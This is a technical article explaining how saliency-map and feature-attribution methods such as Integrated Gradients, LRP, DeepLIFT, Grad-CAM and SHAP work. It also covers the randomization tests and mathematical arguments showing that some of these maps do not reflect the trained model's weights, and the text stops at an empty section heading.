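# Limits of Saliency Maps and Feature Attribution as Explanations of Deep Networks

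## What a saliency map is and how it is computed

A saliency map scores each pixel of an input image for its part in one output of an image classifier. It usually appears as a heat map, with bright pixels for high scores and dark pixels for low ones. If a network labels a photograph "gazelle" and the map is brightest over the head and horns, viewers naturally infer that the head and horns produced the label.

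Saliency maps are a form of feature attribution, a family of methods that score any kind of input feature, such as a pixel, a word, a column in a table of patient records or a DNA base. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) distinguish local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which cover a model's whole logic. Feature attribution as described here is local. It is also post-hoc, meaning that it is computed after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

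People want such explanations because a deep network can have many millions of parameters, and a radiologist cannot learn from looking at them why one scan was classified as "pneumonia". But the methods compute their scores in very different ways, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) note in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that they give inconsistent scores for the same model and input. A reader therefore needs to know how a map was computed before interpreting it.

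### Layers, logits and the gradient

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values and returns one score for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a list of 150,528 values, three per pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(z, 0), where z is the sum. It leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with 0. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 is called inactive for that image.

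A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at each position in the image. The outputs form a grid, called a feature map, that shows where a particular pattern appears. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Most attribution methods explain a class's logit, or raw score, rather than its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit because the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the logit for "cat" fell. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives another reason, using an example in which the output is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, applied to the sum of two inputs. If the first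 input is 100 and the second is 0, the output rises from 0.5 to 1, and the first input gets credit for the full 0.5. If both inputs are 100, each gets 0.25, even though the first input is unchanged. Measured on the sum before the sigmoid, the first input contributes 100 in both cases.

The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input value. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. A ReLU unit passes the incoming gradient on if it is active and replaces it with 0 otherwise.

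### Gradient maps and their noise

Simonyan and colleagues began from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image $x$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So they proposed the map

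$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $f$ is the logit of the chosen class. For colour images they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. One backward pass is enough.

Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether the bright pixels lie on the object. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained without any boxes. This shows that the maps carry information about where objects are, but not that they reveal how the network computed the class.

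Raw gradient maps look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offered an explanation. They took one image, moved it by an amount of noise too small for a person to see, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. If the gradient fluctuates like that, its value at one exact point means less than its average nearby. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

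$$\hat M_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues, judging the maps by eye, found that a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than about 50 copies changed little. They left open whether the speckle accurately reflected a network that depends on scattered pixels. Another version takes absolute values before averaging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives this version and shows that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

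A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, but users often want to know how much each feature contributed to the output. In a linear model with score $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the contribution of feature $i$ is $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input extends this to networks by computing $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, which Shrikumar and colleagues describe as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The resulting maps are crisper than gradient maps, but partly because multiplying by the image copies the image's own edges onto the map. A pixel with value 0 also always scores 0, so if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov and colleagues point out.

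### Saturation, the baseline and Integrated Gradients

Both gradient methods have a deeper problem, called saturation: they can assign zero attribution to a feature that determines the output. Let $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which a tiny network can compute as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The function rises with slope 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and its increase from $f(0) = 0$ is due entirely to $x$, the only input. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so gradient times input is also $2 \times 0 = 0$.

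Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their starting point is that people assign blame by comparison with a case where the cause was absent. The method needs such a case in numerical form, a baseline $x'$: a black image, say, or a vector of zeros standing in for a word. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, collects the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

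$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

For the example with baseline 0, the path visits the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$.

That answer equals $f(2) - f(0)$ because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means the attributions sum to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Comparing the total attribution with the difference in outputs is a quick way to detect a sum with too few steps.

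Sundararajan and colleagues also ask for linearity in the attribution method. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, $a f + b g$, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of the attributions for $f$ and $g$. The models themselves can be nonlinear.

On a linear model Integrated Gradients becomes very simple. With $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ the gradient is $w_i$ at every point of the path, so the integral is $w_i$ and

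$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\, w_i .$$

Take weights (2, −1), no constant, input (3, 1) and baseline (1, 0). The attributions are 4 and −1. They sum to 3, and the output does go from 2 to 5. (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, print half this value, $w_i/2$, for the linear case. An extra factor of $\alpha$ has slipped into their integral, and completeness rules the result out.)

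Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each feature. From the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second feature changes along the path. Neither result is a mistake, but each compares the input with a different baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret the map. Changing the path also changes the split, and any smooth path between the same two points satisfies completeness.

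Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight-line path is special because it is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims were later found. It provides four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a specified class of methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, zero credit for features the model ignores, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity.

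Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that if a method satisfies completeness and linearity and gives zero credit to ignored features, its scores equal the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If the scores also vary smoothly with the model, the remainder can grow no faster than the model's curvature, and it is zero for a linear model. Methods that meet these conditions must therefore give similar scores on nearly linear models, even if their formulas look quite different. The bound also grows with the number of features, so for a photograph it is loose unless the model is very close to linear.

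### Methods that change the backward pass

Several methods keep the layer-by-layer structure of backpropagation and replace its rules. Together they go by the name of modified backpropagation.

Guided Backpropagation came out of an attempt to visualise what individual units in the upper layers respond to. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that an earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, gave no recognisable pictures for the higher layers of a network without pooling. Their fix concerns the ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal where the unit was inactive on the way forward, and the deconvolutional network blocks it where the backward signal is negative. Guided Backpropagation blocks it in both cases. If $a$ is the unit's activation and $R$ the signal arriving from above, the unit passes down

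$$R \cdot \mathbf 1[a > 0]\cdot \mathbf 1[R > 0].$$

The pictures are much sharper. Springenberg and colleagues stated that the result is not a true gradient. Because the rule discards negative signals, evidence against a class can disappear from the picture.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, aims to divide the output itself among the inputs. It starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its logit. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

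$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\cdot)}\, R_j .$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$ of the layer above, and the small $\epsilon$, which takes the sign of the sum beside it, keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero. Other layers can use other rules. Shrikumar and colleagues found that in a ReLU network, if the denominator includes the bias and $\epsilon$ goes to zero, this basic rule reduces to gradient times input, because the denominator at each layer cancels against the activation in the numerator of the next. LRP in its basic form therefore seems to have the saturation problem too, although Smilkov and colleagues list it among the methods that address saturation.

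DeepLIFT does deal with it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network twice, once on the input and once on a reference input, which plays the role of the baseline. Every unit then has a difference from its reference activation. Where backpropagation uses the slope of a ReLU at a point, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the slope between the two runs,

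$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x},$$

with $\Delta x$ the difference in what goes into the unit and $\Delta y$ the difference in what comes out. These multipliers combine through the layers just as derivatives do. Multiplying the final one by the input's own difference from the reference gives the contribution, and the contributions satisfy completeness. The cost is one backward pass, where Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds. In the 2016 version of the work, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing two planted patterns, GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both, and gradient times input missed GATA.

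The Rescale rule can also miss a relevant input. For the minimum of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference of zero, it assigns all the credit to the smaller input, although the output depends on both. Another rule, RevealCancel, tracks positive and negative contributions separately so that both inputs receive credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues also object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, the networks ReLU(ReLU($x_1$) − 1 − ReLU($x_2$)) and ReLU(ReLU($x_1$ − 1) − ReLU($x_2$)) agree on every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, since it depends only on the function. (Sarpong and Commey's summary table lists the Rescale rule as having this invariance,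 which the example contradicts.) It is debatable whether depending on how a network is built is a defect. Someone studying the network's structure might welcome it, but someone comparing two training runs would not.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues in 2016, gives up on individual pixels. It works at the last convolutional layer, where each feature map $A^k$ still has a rough spatial layout but responds to larger patterns. For class $c$ it computes

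$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

with $Z$ the number of positions in the grid. In words: find how strongly the logit responds to each feature map on average, add up the maps with those weights, and discard whatever comes out negative. The aim is a map specific to one class, so that a photograph of a dog and a cat gives one region for "dog" and another for "cat".

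The grid at that layer is small, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph, which produces the map's smooth blobs. Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness over pixels. For finer detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, like Guided Backpropagation, it drops negative signals.

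### LIME and SHAP

All the methods so far need access to the inside of the network. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs only the ability to run it. For an image, LIME first cuts the picture into patches. It then makes many altered copies, each with some patches hidden, records the model's output for every copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when patch $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the linear model is $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, and LIME chooses the scores $\phi_i$ to minimise

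$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations that use too many patches. The user chooses the patches, filler and weight, and different choices give different maps.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, removes some of that freedom by borrowing the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. The motive is easiest to see with two redundant features. Let $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at the input (1, 1). Hiding either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so a one-at-a-time test finds that neither matters. The Shapley value adds the features one after another, in every possible order, and averages what each adds on arrival. Here whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets ½. In general, for $d$ features with index set $N$,

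$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present.

SHAP also satisfies completeness. Computing exact values takes about $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions approximate them. KernelSHAP fits a linear model as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are the Shapley values. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP as averaging DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. Computing $v$ when only some features are present also requires choosing how to fill in the missing ones, either with values from a baseline or with values likely given the remaining features. The two methods agree only if the features are independent.

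SHAP and Integrated Gradients can produce different attributions even with the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the full output of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley value attributes ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

For the one-variable function $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the methods that apply to it give the following.

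| Method | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | The function is flat at 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 × 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.4 | about 0.006 | Very few noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | The network's one ReLU is inactive |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | All the relevance goes to the bias |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | Half the path has slope 1, over a distance of 2 |
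| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule, reference 0 | 1 | The slope between the two runs is ½, over a distance of 2 |
| SHAP, baseline 0 | 1 | The output with x minus the output without it |

### Drawing and comparing maps

Two maps with identical scores can look quite different, depending on how the scores are drawn. Scores can be negative, so a map must either show negative values in their own colour or use absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, where a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark background produce gradients of opposite sign. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative. Smilkov and colleagues also recommend capping scores at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest and can leave the map almost entirely black without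 a cap.

Researchers who compare maps need numbers, and two measures come up constantly. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images $p$ and $q$ through their brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + C_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + C_2)}{(\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+C_1)(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ denotes a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the covariance, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical images score 1. Software usually computes the score in small windows and averages the results.

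Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and asks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order. Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank. With $n$ pixels and no ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Signs matter a great deal here. Compare the three-pixel maps (−3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 2). With absolute values they are identical and $\rho$ is 1. With signs it is −0.5. Adebayo and colleagues report rank correlation both ways for this reason, and warn that measuring how alike two pictures look to a person is still an open research problem.

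### Uses in 2025 and 2026, and what a map must do

Feature attribution is still widely used. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them, and name debugging, user trust and regulation among its purposes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau point to healthcare and self-driving as fields where opaque models now perform critical tasks. The methods are also used for much more than photographs. A fast, exact version of SHAP explains the decision-tree models common with tabular data, and a version of LRP has become a standard tool for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Legal pressure also encourages their use. Bodria and colleagues cite the clauses on meaningful explanations of automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, though lawyers disagree about what those clauses require.

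For any of these purposes, a saliency map must depend on the model. A map that would look the same for a different model cannot help anyone debug this one, and some popular methods fail tests of this dependence, in which researchers randomize the network's weights and check whether the map changes. The map must also mean something to a person. It can meet either requirement without the other. A printout of all the network's weights depends on the model but is meaningless to a reader, and someone could draw a clear outline of the bird in a photograph without using the model. Bodria and colleagues include both requirements in their definition of an explanation, which has to be comprehensible to humans and an accurate proxy of the model. Pixels may be the wrong unit for making explanations comprehensible, and some researchers use concepts such as stripes instead.

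A map must also be actionable, meaning that someone can use it to choose a step and predict its effect. Sundararajan and colleagues had this in mind when they imagined a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a diagnosis and compensates for the model's weaknesses. Suppose the bright region is a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. The doctor then needs to know whether covering the stamp would change the diagnosis, and the developer needs to know whether retraining on images without the stamp would fix the fault.

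## Checking that the map depends on the trained model

A saliency map depends on the image, the attribution method, the network's architecture and its weights. Only the weights hold what the network learned from its training data, and nobody can tell how much they affected a map just by looking at it.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the model has learned. In both, the tester destroys what the model has learned, recomputes the map for the same image, and measures how similar the new map is to the old one. If the two are nearly identical, the original map depended very little on what the model had learned.

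### Randomizing the weights

The model parameter randomization test starts with a trained network, one image and one class. The tester computes and stores the map, then replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and computes the map again. The tester repeats this one layer at a time, moving down the network until no learned weights remain, and compares each new map with the stored one. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization.

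The cascade randomizes the last layer first, which makes the network useless as a classifier because even perfect features then produce arbitrary logits. A map that explains the classification should therefore change at this step, before the cascade reaches the lower layers.

The other version randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest trained, which isolates that layer's influence on the map, whereas a change at the tenth step of the cascade reflects the combined effect of ten randomized layers.

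Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They randomized it in 17 blocks, resetting the biases and normalization variables along with the weights. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). Some were convolutional and others were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

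They compared the maps by SSIM and by rank correlation, both with and without absolute values. A fourth measure calculates how strongly edges run in each direction within each small cell of a map, then correlates the results for the two maps. To get a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared attribution maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with maps of pure noise. All four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero, so chance similarity between unrelated maps doesn't explain a high score after randomization.

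### Permuting the labels

In the data randomization test, the tester shuffles the labels among the training images, so that a handwritten 3 may now carry the label 8, and trains a new network of the same architecture until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can only do this by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. The tester then computes maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels.

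The memorizing network was trained on the same pictures as the other one, but with labels that have no real relationship to them. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations stay the same after the shuffle, they never explained anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis. They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, not on Inception v3. Its drawback is that it requires a second training run.

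### Which maps changed

Gradient maps changed in both tests. Grad-CAM maps did too, and their regions became more disconnected when the labels were random. Grad-CAM's result is less clear than the gradient's, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were among the highest, along with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Whether it passes therefore depends partly on the measure. Variants of Grad-CAM do not necessarily pass. Later experiments found that Grad-CAM++, which aggregates only positive gradients, is insensitive to the weights.

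In a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues state that the Guided Backpropagation map does not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but that randomizing the lower layers distorts it. Even with every weight random, the map still looks a lot like the input image. The researchers had originally reported that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, however many layers they randomized. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) confirms that the original code contained a bug. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

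Even with the correction, a Guided Backpropagation map cannot help a developer find a fault in the network's higher layers. Those layers combine features into classes, and the map looks the same whatever they compute.

In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, along the same curve as the plain gradient's. The randomization had scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, while the overall picture changed little. With the digits, Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake a map from the memorizing network for a legitimate one.

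Adebayo et al. (2018) concluded that methods that fail their randomization tests are unfit for any task that depends on the model or its training data, such as debugging. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the tasks used in the tests confound the results. At least three separate mechanisms cause the failures, and each can be derived mathematically without relying on the tests.

### Why a random convolution can draw edges

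An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no model and no training. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found a striking resemblance. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to it by SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues also blanked out everything in an image except its edges and recomputed the maps. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones.

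A map that only traces the edges in a photograph can mislead anyone who already knows what the photograph shows. A bird's edges are mostly in the regions one would expect a bird classifier to use, so the map seems to confirm that the classifier works properly.

A very small network is enough to produce the effect. Let $x$ be a grey image and $w$ a single 3 × 3 filter with random weights. The network applies the filter everywhere, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up, an operation called sum-pooling:

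$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w*x)_{ij} = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} w_{kl}\, x_{i-k,\,j-l}.$$

Away from the border, each pixel feeds into nine of these units. Write $a_{ij} = 1$ if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. A unit passes the gradient on only if it is active, so the derivative for a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}.$$

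The derivative depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active, and the pixel's own brightness no longer appears in it. In a uniform part of the image, the nine units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there has the same derivative, which is the sum of the filter's weights if the units are active and 0 if they are inactive. Near an edge, only some of the nine may be active, and the derivative then takes a different value.

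A one-row version with three weights shows this in numbers. Take the filter (2, −3, 2) and a stretch of a longer row of pixels that jumps from dark to bright: 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. In the flat dark part each unit receives 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and in the flat bright part 5, so the units in both are active. The unit at the last dark pixel receives 2 − 3 + 10 = 9 and is active too. Only the unit at the first bright pixel is inactive, because it receives 2 − 15 + 10 = −3. The derivatives for the second to seventh pixels are then

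$$1,\quad 1,\quad -1,\quad 4,\quad -1,\quad 1.$$

The derivatives equal 1 in both flat parts, although one is five times as bright as the other, and vary at the boundary. A heat map of them therefore traces an edge, even though the filter is untrained. Another random filter may miss this edge, because it shows only if a unit at the boundary is inactive while those in the flat parts are active, or the reverse. The filter (1, 1, 1) leaves every unit active, so the derivative is 3 everywhere and the edge disappears. If the three weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, about 28% of filters trace this particular edge. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that a similar principle may hold for stacked convolutional layers.

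Even networks with random weights capture some features of images. Adebayo and colleagues point out that other researchers have used untrained convolutional networks to remove noise from photographs and fill in missing parts. A map that does not depend on the weights may therefore still contain information about the architecture, but this is useful only for questions about the architecture.

### Why multiplying by the input redraws the image

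Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still show the bird when the weights are random because both use the photograph as a multiplier. Gradient times input multiplies by the photograph itself, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by its difference from the baseline. On a linear model with a black baseline, both methods give pixel $i$ the score $x_i w_i$, so random weights produce a map that is the photograph multiplied by noise.

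The effect is most extreme on MNIST. Background pixels are exactly 0, so they score 0 whatever the weights are. All the non-zero scores therefore fall inside the digit, and any model would give a 7-shaped map for a picture of a 7.

The same arithmetic explains the two rank correlations. If a bright pixel has value 0.9, a dark one has value 0.1, and their weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, the dark pixel gets the larger absolute score only when its weight is more than nine times as large in magnitude as the bright pixel's. This happens about 7% of the time, so the order of the absolute scores mostly follows brightness and hardly changes from one random model to the next. But each score is equally likely to be positive or negative, so when pixels are ranked by signed score, the rankings from two independent draws have an average correlation of zero.

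Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying images by pairs of random vectors in place of gradients. The input's structure dominated the products, especially for sparse images such as digits.

The outline in an Integrated Gradients map seems legitimate, because the method measures contributions relative to a baseline, and a pixel that is black in both the input and the baseline should score 0. The scores also responded to the weights once their signs were taken into account. But seeing the bird in the map doesn't show that the model recognised it, because the multiplication makes the bird visible in any case. Drawing positive and negative scores in different colours helps, as does putting a map from a randomized network next to the one from the trained network.

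### Why later layers lose their influence

Modified backpropagation fails in another way, for a reason that comes from linear algebra. *When Explanations Lie* examines eight such methods, including LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT, and finds that the maps from all of them except DeepLIFT are independent of the later layers' parameters.

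The argument is cleanest for the $z^+$ rule, a version of LRP that passes relevance down only through positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j, \qquad w^+ = \max(w, 0).$$

Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation rely on this rule too. For a given image the fractions are fixed numbers, and none of them is negative. Each step down through the network is therefore multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole map is

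$$R = A_1 A_2 \cdots A_n\, r .$$

Here $A_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels, and $r$ is the starting relevance, which is non-zero only for the class under explanation. *When Explanations Lie* proves that, under certain conditions, a product of this kind tends towards a matrix of rank one as the number of factors grows. A rank-one matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are single vectors, and then

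$$R = c\,(\gamma^\top r).$$

The part in brackets is one number. Choosing another class changes $r$ and therefore that number, but the pattern over the pixels is always $c$. Software rescales a map before drawing it, which removes even the change in the number. Randomizing the top layers also leaves the pattern unchanged, because it alters only the matrices at the right-hand end of the product. The activations in the lower layers stay the same, so their matrices do too, and the product of those matrices already turns any vector into a multiple of $c$.

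The proof starts with the cone formed by all mixtures of the columns of $A_1$ with no negative weights. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is such a mixture, because the entries of $A_2$ are the weights on the columns of $A_1$ and none of them is negative. All the columns of $A_1A_2$ therefore lie inside the first cone. By the same reasoning, the columns of $A_1A_2A_3$ lie inside the cone that the columns of $A_1A_2$ span. Each further layer can narrow the cone or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it. If the cone shrinks to a single line, every column is a multiple of one vector, so the product has rank one.

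The theorem assumes that the product converges, and it excludes products with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles. Two vectors without negative entries are at right angles only if no position is non-zero in both, so in a network this would mean that two classes use entirely separate pathways through every layer. The simplest example of an excluded product is the identity matrix, which mixes nothing. The mixing also has to continue with depth, because if successive layers approached the identity, the cone could stop narrowing while it was still wide.

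How quickly the classes merge depends on how much the columns overlap. Under the $z^+$ rule each column sums to 1, since a unit passes down all the relevance it receives. The overlap of two columns is the sum, over all positions, of the smaller of their two entries. If every pair of columns overlaps by at least $\delta$, the total absolute difference between two relevance vectors with the same sum shrinks to at most $1 - \delta$ times its previous size at each layer.

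Suppose every layer has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so each layer cuts the difference to a fifth. Two classes that start as far apart as possible end up like this:

| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 22.6° |
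| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 4.6° |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9° |

After three layers no heat map could show the difference. One negative entry can prevent this. The matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

is a rotation, and after three layers it takes the two classes to (−0.352, 0.936) and (−0.936, −0.352). These are still exactly at right angles, and they would be after three hundred layers.

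The theorem alone doesn't show how far the merging goes in practice, because real networks are finite and their layers differ from one another. *When Explanations Lie* tests this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. The maps for a cat class and a dog class were almost identical, so they give no reason for preferring one class to the other. Their L1 difference, which is based on the absolute differences between scores, was 0.000371.

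The same work introduces cosine similarity convergence, a way to measure the merging at each layer. It sends two random relevance vectors down through the network from a chosen layer and records the cosine of the angle between them at each layer below. In the table above, the cosine goes from 0 to 0.923, 0.997 and 0.9999. A value near 1 at the pixels means the map has lost whatever information the chosen layer and those above it supplied. The procedure needs no retraining and no randomized copy of the model, so checking a new rule for passing relevance down takes little compute.

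DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it keeps the signs of the weights. Under its Rescale rule, the step through a layer multiplies by the unmodified weights and by a non-negative slope for each ReLU. The resulting matrices contain negative entries, so their product need not converge to rank one. The RevealCancel rule tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight moves relevance from one to the other, so the net relevance can still differ between classes. *When Explanations Lie* also tested an ablated DeepLIFT, with part of its rule switched off, and found that the relevance vectors did converge.

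The basic rule of LRP also keeps the signs, so the theorem does not apply to it. In a ReLU network, this rule amounts to gradient times input, as described earlier. Interpreting a map labeled "LRP" therefore requires knowing which rule produced it, because the map may be insensitive to the later layers under some rules and may reproduce the input's outline under others.

### Why Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

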